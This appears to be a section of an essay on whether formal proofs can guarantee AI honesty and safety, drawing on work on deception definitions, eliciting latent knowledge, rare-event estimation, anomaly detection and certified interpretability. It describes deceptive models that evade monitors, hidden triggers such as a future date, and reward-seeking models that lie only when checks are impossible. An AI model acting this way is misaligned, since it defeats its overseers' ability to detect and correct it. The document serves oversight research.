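Their definition also depends on which options the model includes. In another example, an automated car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a much worse crash. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob in time for him to steer clear, it strictly harmed him. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to leave the alert out of the model. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people can see exactly what they disagree about. That is a good reason to use the definition when arguing about a past accident,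 but a developer who needs a proof may be the only one choosing the default and the options.

Combining harm with intention creates another gap, because Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent wants it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft foresees the passengers' deaths but doesn't intend them in this sense. An AI system that foresaw mass harm as a side effect of its plan could therefore satisfy the theorem "this system never intends harm". We could count near-certain side effects as intended, as the law sometimes does. But we might then say that a surgeon who operates on a dying patient with little hope of success intends harm, unless we also specify that the patient would have died without the operation.

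### What a proof about a network would have to assume

To prove any of this about a network, we first need a way to establish what the network believes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intention is straightforward to determine in an older kind of AI program, built explicitly from beliefs, desires and intentions. A trained network has no such labelled parts. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition of intent that requires an agent to want an outcome, believe that its act might cause it, and act because of that belief. The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for an agent that has learned which actions lead to reward but has no model of the world.

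One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise whether the network represents a statement as true or false. The theorem could then be that the network never asserts anything the probe classes as false. But this is easiest to prove with a probe that almost never classes anything as false. A developer could also retrain the network until the probe detects no falsehoods, much as computation moved away from the parts that Somani had made easy to verify.

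An overseer would want to test the probe on known lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to do this. When a prompt leads a model to contradict something it said elsewhere, the model may be lying, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. A model told to play a dishonest character may not intend to mislead anybody. Smith and colleagues think questions about a language model's beliefs and goals are hard to settle, and may have no determinate answer. If they have none, a more precise definition will only hide the problem.

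Smith and colleagues also distinguish reflexes from plans. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it isn't reasoning about what they think. They describe a model that summarises loan applications and earns more reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any explicit mention of nationality. The model learns to describe disfavoured applicants in harsher language. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. To find out, researchers could change the model's evidence about what the monitor knows and see whether its summaries change. A theorem about intention would have to cover those altered situations too, so somebody would have to decide which ones to include.

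The proof also needs a model of the listener, since deception depends on what the listener comes to believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes a "naïve" listener who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. This is a reasonable simplification for an experiment, but such a listener learns only from stated facts, while a real buyer may also take a seller's silence about the engine as a good sign. If the developer instead models a listener who ignores everything the network says, no output can give that listener a false belief. The developer can then prove, without looking at the network's weights, that it never deceives anyone.

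Finally, the proof needs a counterfactual baseline, which is the alternative policy in the test for intention and the default in the definitions of harm. Suppose the only alternative we allow our seller is to call every car "in good order". This policy also earns 10.9 points, so it matches the original lie even if we don't guarantee the purchase. The purchase therefore no longer explains a preference for the original policy, and the lie no longer counts as intentional. The theorem "this seller never intentionally misleads a buyer" is now true, although the seller lies exactly as before.

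The overseer should therefore fix the probe, the listener and the baseline in advance, along with the rest of the statement. Otherwise, a developer could keep adjusting any of the three until the theorem was easy to prove. A busy reviewer could miss these changes more easily than a switch from deception to accuracy, because the theorem's title would still contain the word "deception".

### What the model knows and what a human would believe

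*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a difficulty that remains even if we can ask a model questions and train it on the answers. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. People train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

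Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. We want a reporter that translates the predictor's internal representation and so answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that has instead learned to say what a person would believe after watching the video would answer "yes".

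Let H be the set of situations in which people can reliably check the answer. We can state the theorem

R(x) = the correct answer, for every x in H

where R is the reporter. It is a perfectly good theorem, and it may have a short proof. But in H a careful human would believe the truth, so both reporters give the same correct answers and both satisfy it. They disagree only outside H, where nobody can supply the correct answers. Even a bound of 100% with no slack would not tell us which reporter we had, and a judge model trained on human verdicts would be no better placed.

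Adding more checkable cases makes H larger but doesn't remove the problem unless people can check everything that matters. A theorem about how the reporter works might do better, such as one showing that the reporter's answer depends on the predictor's representation of the diamond and not on the predictor's forecast of the video. To state that theorem, someone has to find that representation inside the predictor. If they could do that reliably, they would already have much of what they wanted from the reporter.

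Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider preferring reporters that need less computation, reasoning that predicting a human's beliefs takes extra work. But they add that translating an advanced system's concepts into human ones might take even more. The same doubt applies to choosing the reporter with the shortest proof, which could easily be the one that imitates a human.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

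People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, to argue that nobody could prove an AI system honest. The theorem is that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain lie. Suppose we had such a procedure. To find out whether a program P ever finishes running, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then prints the lie. The new program prints the lie exactly when P finishes, so we could use the procedure to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

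Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs and verifiers that sometimes answer "don't know". It also sets no limit in principle on what can be proved about a fixed network with bounded inputs. If a model reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs and does a fixed amount of work on each. Testing them all would eventually finish, but it would take far too long to be practical.

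Rice's theorem applies again to models with unlimited memory and running time. An overseer can avoid this by limiting the memory and the number of steps. Properties that depend on internal beliefs fall outside the theorem, because two programs could behave identically while one lies and the other is mistaken. These properties are still no easier to prove, mostly because they are hard to define.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even a simplified version of checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning is NP-complete, as is exact verification of local robustness. Young concludes that any system that makes such judgements quickly must be using shortcuts. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and it hasn't stopped researchers from certifying robustness on many thousands of images.

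### Whether a partial definition is enough

Young also argues that no specification of a concept like harm can be complete. Let O be the truth about what is harmful, I the system's specification, and H(O) the uncertainty in O. Young's claim is that the information they share is always less than the whole:

I(O; I) < H(O)

This expresses the common intuition that people have tried to define harm in medicine for millennia and haven't finished. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the general mathematics only gives "less than or equal to". To get "less than", we must assume that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is nearly the conclusion. Philosophers' experience is probably better evidence. Beckers and colleagues quote Ben Bradley's judgement that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that we should replace with better-behaved notions, and the trouble with the car seller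 suggests that deception may be similar.

But an incomplete specification can still be safe if it errs in the right direction, as Ammann's protein test for new viruses does. Young proposes physical bounds of this kind, on a machine's speed, force and reach, in case the software's specification fails. It is harder to find a safe direction to err in when the danger is deception. A chatbot that says less tells fewer lies, but it can mislead people by leaving things out.

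Partial definitions are easier to defend in settings that supply the missing pieces. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that applies the three clauses to every possible situation in two small games and blocks any policy that deceives. In both games, the agent learned the best honest policy. A cruder method, which removed all of the agent's influence on the other player, left it unable to learn anything in the game where it had to communicate to score. So a definition of deception can forbid lies and still permit useful communication. However, each variable had only two or three values, and the researchers fixed the other player's policy and supplied a safe policy to start from. They warn that checking every situation may be intractable in larger problems.

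A car dealer's chatbot is somewhere between those games and a general assistant. Suppose it has access to the dealer's record of each car's known faults. We might try to prove that, for every record and every customer message up to some length, the chatbot lists all the recorded faults before it accepts payment. The record replaces the network's beliefs, full disclosure is the baseline, and the theorem assumes only that the customer reads the list. This doesn't define deception, and the chatbot could still flatter the customer or play down a serious fault. But it would prevent the lie our seller told, and a court or regulator could understand the theorem's statement.

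Such a theorem is worth having, and people who doubt that anyone can define deception in general could accept it. But its value depends on mechanics continuing to record the faults they find. Once the dealer has to prove the theorem to stay in business, the easiest way to sell a faulty car is to tell the mechanics not to write the fault down. A general assistant has no equivalent of the dealer's record, because its users can ask about anything and its knowledge is spread through its weights. Somebody would have to read its beliefs from the network itself, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

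## Theorems that avoid defining deception

An overseer may not need a definition of deception. A model that deceives people in order to do something terrible must eventually do it, and people can recognise many terrible acts without knowing what the model believed or intended. The model's internal workings might also change when it stops behaving well, and software could look for that change. Some researchers have therefore tried to make guarantees about dangerous outputs or the mechanisms that produce outputs. But people still have to choose parts of these guarantees, and pressure to produce proofs can distort those choices too.

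### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

Suppose we have a catastrophe detector, a program C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. For a model M and inputs x drawn from a distribution D, the theorem is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ p

or in words, the detector flags the model's output on at most a share p of inputs. Gross's judge model would be one such detector.

This has the same form as a theorem about accuracy, except that harmless mistakes don't count as failures. So p can be as low as one in a billion even for a model that often gets things wrong. For the Max-of-K networks, no accuracy bound can rule out a rare trigger, because accuracy also counts the harmless mistakes.

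Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate. If the failure rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance that N samples show no failures is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

N ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

If the standard is one failure in a billion answers, the overseer needs about three billion samples without a failure. At 1,000 answers a second, this takes five weeks, and the overseer has to start again whenever the developer changes the model. The model must also be much safer than the standard to pass reliably. For a 95% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about one in 58 billion.

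If a million samples contain no catastrophes, we can conclude only that the catastrophe rate is probably below three in a million. A model that answers a billion messages a day could still cause up to 3,000 catastrophes a day.

Even a huge test can miss a failure that occurs only under specific conditions. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that looking inside the model is a more promising way to find such failures than watching its outputs.

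### Estimating the rate of events nobody has seen

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose an event that is easy to define, instead of a catastrophe: the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token out of 48,262. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn at random from distributions such as English words or pieces of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one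 in a billion, and allowed each method to run the model only 65,536 times.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change in distribution. Suppose a model produces the target token only when its input ends in two semicolons, and each semicolon has a probability of one in 1,000. The event then has a probability of one in a million. If we instead put in each semicolon half the time, a quarter of our samples will show the event. Each semicolon is now 500 times as common, so we count each of these samples as (1/500)², or four millionths, of an event. A quarter of four millionths is one in a million, the correct probability.

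The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to observe the event. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token.

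Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. But importance sampling works by finding inputs that cause the event, so Wu and Hilton consider it at least as hard as searching for those inputs in adversarial training. If the search never finds an input that the model treats as evidence that the year is 2032, the estimate will probably be zero.

A mistaken estimate of zero is the worst one an overseer could receive. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

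p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. If the truth is one in a million, an estimate of one in 1,000 scores about 5.9 and an estimate of one in a billion scores about 992, so the formula penalises false reassurance far more than false alarm. It is undefined when q is zero, and the researchers had to adjust the estimates to avoid this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules that can handle zeros. It also presents an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, could be nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and each step is easy to measure.

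ARC's most recent advance uses no samples. If a neuron's total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs that input when it is positive and zero otherwise, calculus shows that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks made of MLP layers.

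The algorithm represents the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates those of each layer from the layer before. This calculation is exact for multiplication by the weights and approximate for the neurons' responses. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate.

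Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for wide networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, their best algorithm can reach a given small error with roughly 1/n of the computation that sampling needs. The proof assumes that polynomials describe the neurons' responses. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 more realistic neurons, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Their advantage also grew as the event became rarer, which is what an overseer would want.

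However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. The proved error is also an average over random weights, so it doesn't limit the error for any one network. Training makes weights far from random, and training a network to have a low estimated failure rate would favour weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC has opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, but it also uses random networks.

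### When the detector becomes the target

Michael Winer, one of the researchers behind the cumulant method, describes the larger plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC would watch a model's training for new structure, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Winer wants the estimator to withstand being trained against, and the detector has to withstand it too.

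Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, and the detector recognises 90% of these. The developer trains the model until the detector flags only one output in a billion. Even if training doesn't turn any flagged catastrophes into unflagged ones, the 10% that the detector originally missed may remain, at a rate of one in ten million. The theorem is true, but the real rate of catastrophe would then be about 100 times the rate in the theorem.

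Winer says the plan needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and he considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Some catastrophes are fairly easy to recognise from an output, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, but others are harder, such as advice that gradually persuades a government to hand over control of its power grid. To flag that advice, the detector would have to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, so C would have to include the definition that the overseer hoped to avoid. Winer recognises a form of this problem, because he wants to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good.

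The input distribution can also become a target. If D consists of messages from 2026, inputs that convince the model it is 2032 might make up one in a trillion. A model that causes a catastrophe on every such input would still meet a bound of one in a billion, but once 2032 arrives, every input will be of this kind. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has suggested a trigger that is even harder to include in D, namely the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody can yet factorise. Any distribution that people can write down today would give the correct factors a negligible probability.

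Estimating how often real users type certain things requires sampling real messages. Winer thinks this is acceptable because nothing has shaped nature to fool us, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. He makes an exception for people who deliberately poison the data. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, need a similar exception. Wu and Hilton cite them as a reason inputs that are rare in training can become common later. An overseer could respond by proving the bound for many distributions, including some chosen by an opponent.

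### The right output for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to notice when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. In the vault example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the cameras show a diamond before the theft because the diamond is there, and afterwards because the thief's screen displays one. An overseer who could explain the normal video might be able to check whether the same explanation still holds, without defining theft or deception.

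Let T be a set of trusted inputs, for which people have good grounds to believe that the outputs are what they seem. Let E be an explanation of why the model's outputs look good on T. The claim about a new input x is then

M(x) looks good for the reasons given in E

To establish this, software would first have to find E. It might then disable every part of the network that E doesn't use and check whether M(x) still looks good. If M(x) no longer looks good, the output depended on something that played no role in the trusted cases, and the overseer would treat the output as an anomaly.

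Winer thinks a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But he says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on finding explanations. The closest that work on compact proofs has come to a result is the crosscoder experiment, in which a planted trigger made a model's features interact more strongly.

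A major difficulty is deciding what counts as the same reason. A detailed enough description of a network's computation differs between any two inputs, while a loose enough one gives the same reason for every output, namely that the weights and the input led to it. The overseer needs a level of detail at which the thief's screen counts as a new reason but a new light bulb in the vault does not.

A developer would have an incentive to choose a loose description. If the software raises a false alarm for one answer in 10,000, a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce 100,000 false alarms daily. The easiest way to reduce them is to accept more variation as normal. Each change would make it easier for a real deception to pass, but the theorem would still have the title "same reasons as on trusted data".

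The trusted data may also contain deception. Suppose a model gives whatever answer will win approval. It answers every trusted question truthfully because the people who assembled T could check the truth. Later it gives a false answer that nobody can check, again to win approval. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it quite possible that current training methods will lead to powerful models that seek reward and try to avoid penalties for bad behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection could miss such a model entirely, because the same mechanism would produce its lies and its trusted answers.

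A more detailed explanation might help. E could include that the model estimates whether people can check an answer, and that on T it always estimates that they can. An answer that depends on the opposite estimate would then count as an anomaly. But an overseer who could find in E that the model makes this estimate would already have good reason to distrust the model.

### Giving up certainty for an estimate

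ARC's plan relies on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving that the estimate is right. The standard example is to assume that two things are independent unless they have a known connection.

Suppose a model has two safeguards, each of which fails on one input in 1,000, and a catastrophe requires both to fail. Without knowing more, we can prove only that the catastrophe rate is at most one in 1,000, because the safeguards might fail on the same inputs. In a heuristic argument, we would treat the failures as independent and estimate one in a million. We would likewise assume that small errors inside a network mostly cancel, whereas a compact proof has to cover the worst case.

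Winer still wants these arguments to be stricter than sampling, in that they should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 520 of the 1,000 we check do. Sampling suggests 52% for the whole range. Winer would start from a general argument that the share should be about half and let the 1,000 results change the answer only for those 1,000 numbers, so his estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. The same caution makes sense for a model that might deceive its testers, because its good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

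Heuristic arguments are easier than proofs to game by leaving out facts. Omitting an important fact from a compact proof usually weakens the bound, but omitting one from a heuristic argument can make the result look better. If two safeguards each fail on one input in 1,000, and always on the same inputs, a developer who hides this overlap can treat the failures as independent and report a catastrophe rate of one in a million, when the true rate is one in 1,000. Training could cause the same error without anybody intending it, by making the safeguards fail together in a way that the estimator doesn't detect.

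Winer and his colleagues believe that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is some structural reason that a better argument could include, though people may not find it in time. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, an overseer given only the finished network might be unable to explain it. ARC therefore wants to record each new piece of structure as training creates it. Winer admits that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

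Somebody may also have to decide which facts deserve an explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued that an explanation-finder with limited compute would need a way to allocate its effort, and that nobody knew how to provide one. This could matter a lot for deception, since a rare deceptive mechanism might seem too unimportant to explain. A later reply to Matolcsi says that ARC now plans a family of estimators, one for each amount of compute, and probably doesn't need a rule for allocating effort.

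In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He is fairly confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks finding them is less likely than not to be tractable. If they exist and can be found, heuristic arguments could reduce the pressure to choose irrelevant theorems, because people could estimate the catastrophe rate instead of settling for whatever they can prove. But they would have to trust the estimator much more than they now have to trust a proof checker.

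### Certified circuits, neighbourhoods and blocks

Other researchers keep the certainty of proof and apply it to claims about a network's parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably behave like the whole network. Let G be the full network, C the circuit (no longer the detector), and Z a region of inputs around some chosen images. With every component outside the circuit fixed at a constant value, they prove

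‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ, for every z in Z

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and δ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. Their software joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input and asks a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. It removes one component at a time for as long as the proof still succeeds.

The proofs make a substantial difference. The table compares these circuits with ones the same search found by testing sample inputs. A circuit counts as robust if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

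| Image task | Robust circuits, found by sampling | Robust circuits, found by proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but sampling took less than a second. All the networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. Hadad and colleagues also prove circuits robust when the remaining components vary over a range of values instead of staying constant.

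"Minimal circuit" can mean several things. In a toy example, removing any one of a circuit's three components breaks it, but removing a particular two at once leaves a single component that works on its own. The circuit is minimal in the sense that no single component can be removed, yet it is three times as large as necessary. A developer who wants to claim that a network contains nothing superfluous could choose this weaker sense.

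*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attention head in a language model keeps attending to the same token when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Earlier researchers had used ordinary inspection to identify two heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) as detecting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts. For very small changes to the input, they could certify the behaviour of one head on every prompt, but that of the other on only one prompt.

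At this radius, though, the theorem does not cover any other sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a radius two to four times as large is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution. They extended the method to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), which took about 45 minutes per sample. Past the first layer, their published results rely on an error term that they estimate from samples and enlarge for safety, so those results are not full proofs.

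The claims proved about the largest models are the weakest. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for "blocks" (layers) of models with up to three billion parameters. Each certificate records how closely a replacement block reproduces the original on a fixed set of prompts (only two in one GPT-2 experiment). The replacement has the same design as the original and a copy of its weights, so the only differences come from details of the calculation. An overseer can learn from the certificate that the copying worked, but nothing about what the block does.

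Andric also proves a general theorem in Lean that bounds how much small errors in each block can add up across a model. The theorem requires an error limit for every possible input, but the certificates only measure errors on the chosen prompts. Andric states clearly that the certificates are empirical summaries, not formal proofs. A regulator who saw the words "certified", "Lean" and "three billion parameters" on the same page could easily miss the distinction.

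### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" proves

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how far an interpretable stand-in can differ from the part of a model it describes. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible. One such stand-in is a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. Another is a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer. People then read the features as an account of what the model is doing.

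In the opening example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to disease. After a slight rewording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. In tests on GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features in the top 20 in the worst layer. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about two remained. Several other stand-ins held up better. Some of the change may be legitimate, because the single-synonym replacements also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

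Ladner and Althoff then use a verifier to prove an upper bound on the largest difference between a layer and its stand-in over a region of possible activity. An attack that searches for large differences gives a lower bound. Both bounds rise in GPT-2's later layers, so the stand-ins are less faithful there, and a better verifier wouldn't change this. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in its loss reduced the certified difference by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive a rewording for only two or three of its 20 strongest features.

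These guarantees cover one layer at a time. The researchers build each region from samples of that layer's activity and cannot yet link the regions into a proof about the whole model. They have also verified stand-ins for layers of a Llama model with a billion parameters.

Ladner and Althoff's most useful warning for an overseer is that stability alone is not enough. A stand-in that always showed the same reassuring features, whatever the model did, would get a perfect stability score, and the proof of that score would be short. They therefore also require the stand-in to be faithful. They add that even a faithful stand-in may be incomplete, because it might have no feature for the dangerous thing.

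A feature's name, which another language model usually writes, is also a weak point. Suppose somebody proves that feature 4,012, labelled "concealing information", stays inactive for every rewording of a prompt. The proof covers only the feature's activation, a number computed by a formula, and not whether the label is accurate. If the feature responds to words such as "secret" and "hidden", a model could conceal information without activating it. All these theorems about mechanisms prove much less than a claim about intent would, because that claim would have to connect many such parts to what the model is trying to achieve.

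### How an overseer could discover a mismatch

The three kinds of statement leave different choices open, and their failures would come to light in different ways.

| Statement | What people must specify | Who would probably specify it | How a mismatch would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes are rarer than p | The detector, the input distribution and p | The overseer, using the developer's data on real inputs | The detector misses a catastrophe that people recognise, or real inputs differ from D |
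| The output has the same reasons as on trusted data | The trusted inputs, and how much variation still counts as the same reason | The developer, with software that finds the explanation | Deliberate tampering raises no alarm |
| A mechanism works as described | The component, its label, the region of inputs and the tolerance | The researchers who study the model | The behaviour occurs while the certified part is inactive |

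An overseer can test a catastrophe detector before trusting any theorem about it. People can write dangerous outputs, disguise them in various ways and check whether the detector flags them, without needing a deceptive model or knowing what any model believes. A probe for lies is much harder to test because researchers lack reliable examples of lies. Testing the detector this way works only for catastrophes that people can recognise from the output, and a developer who trains against the detector will need somebody else to keep inventing new test outputs.

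Anomaly detection would be most useful for the remaining catastrophes, where the output looks fine, but the overseer can test a detector only on kinds of tampering that somebody has thought of. The obvious test for a certified mechanism is to disable the certified part and see whether the behaviour persists, as it mostly did in Somani's larger model. An overseer should run this test before giving the proof much weight.
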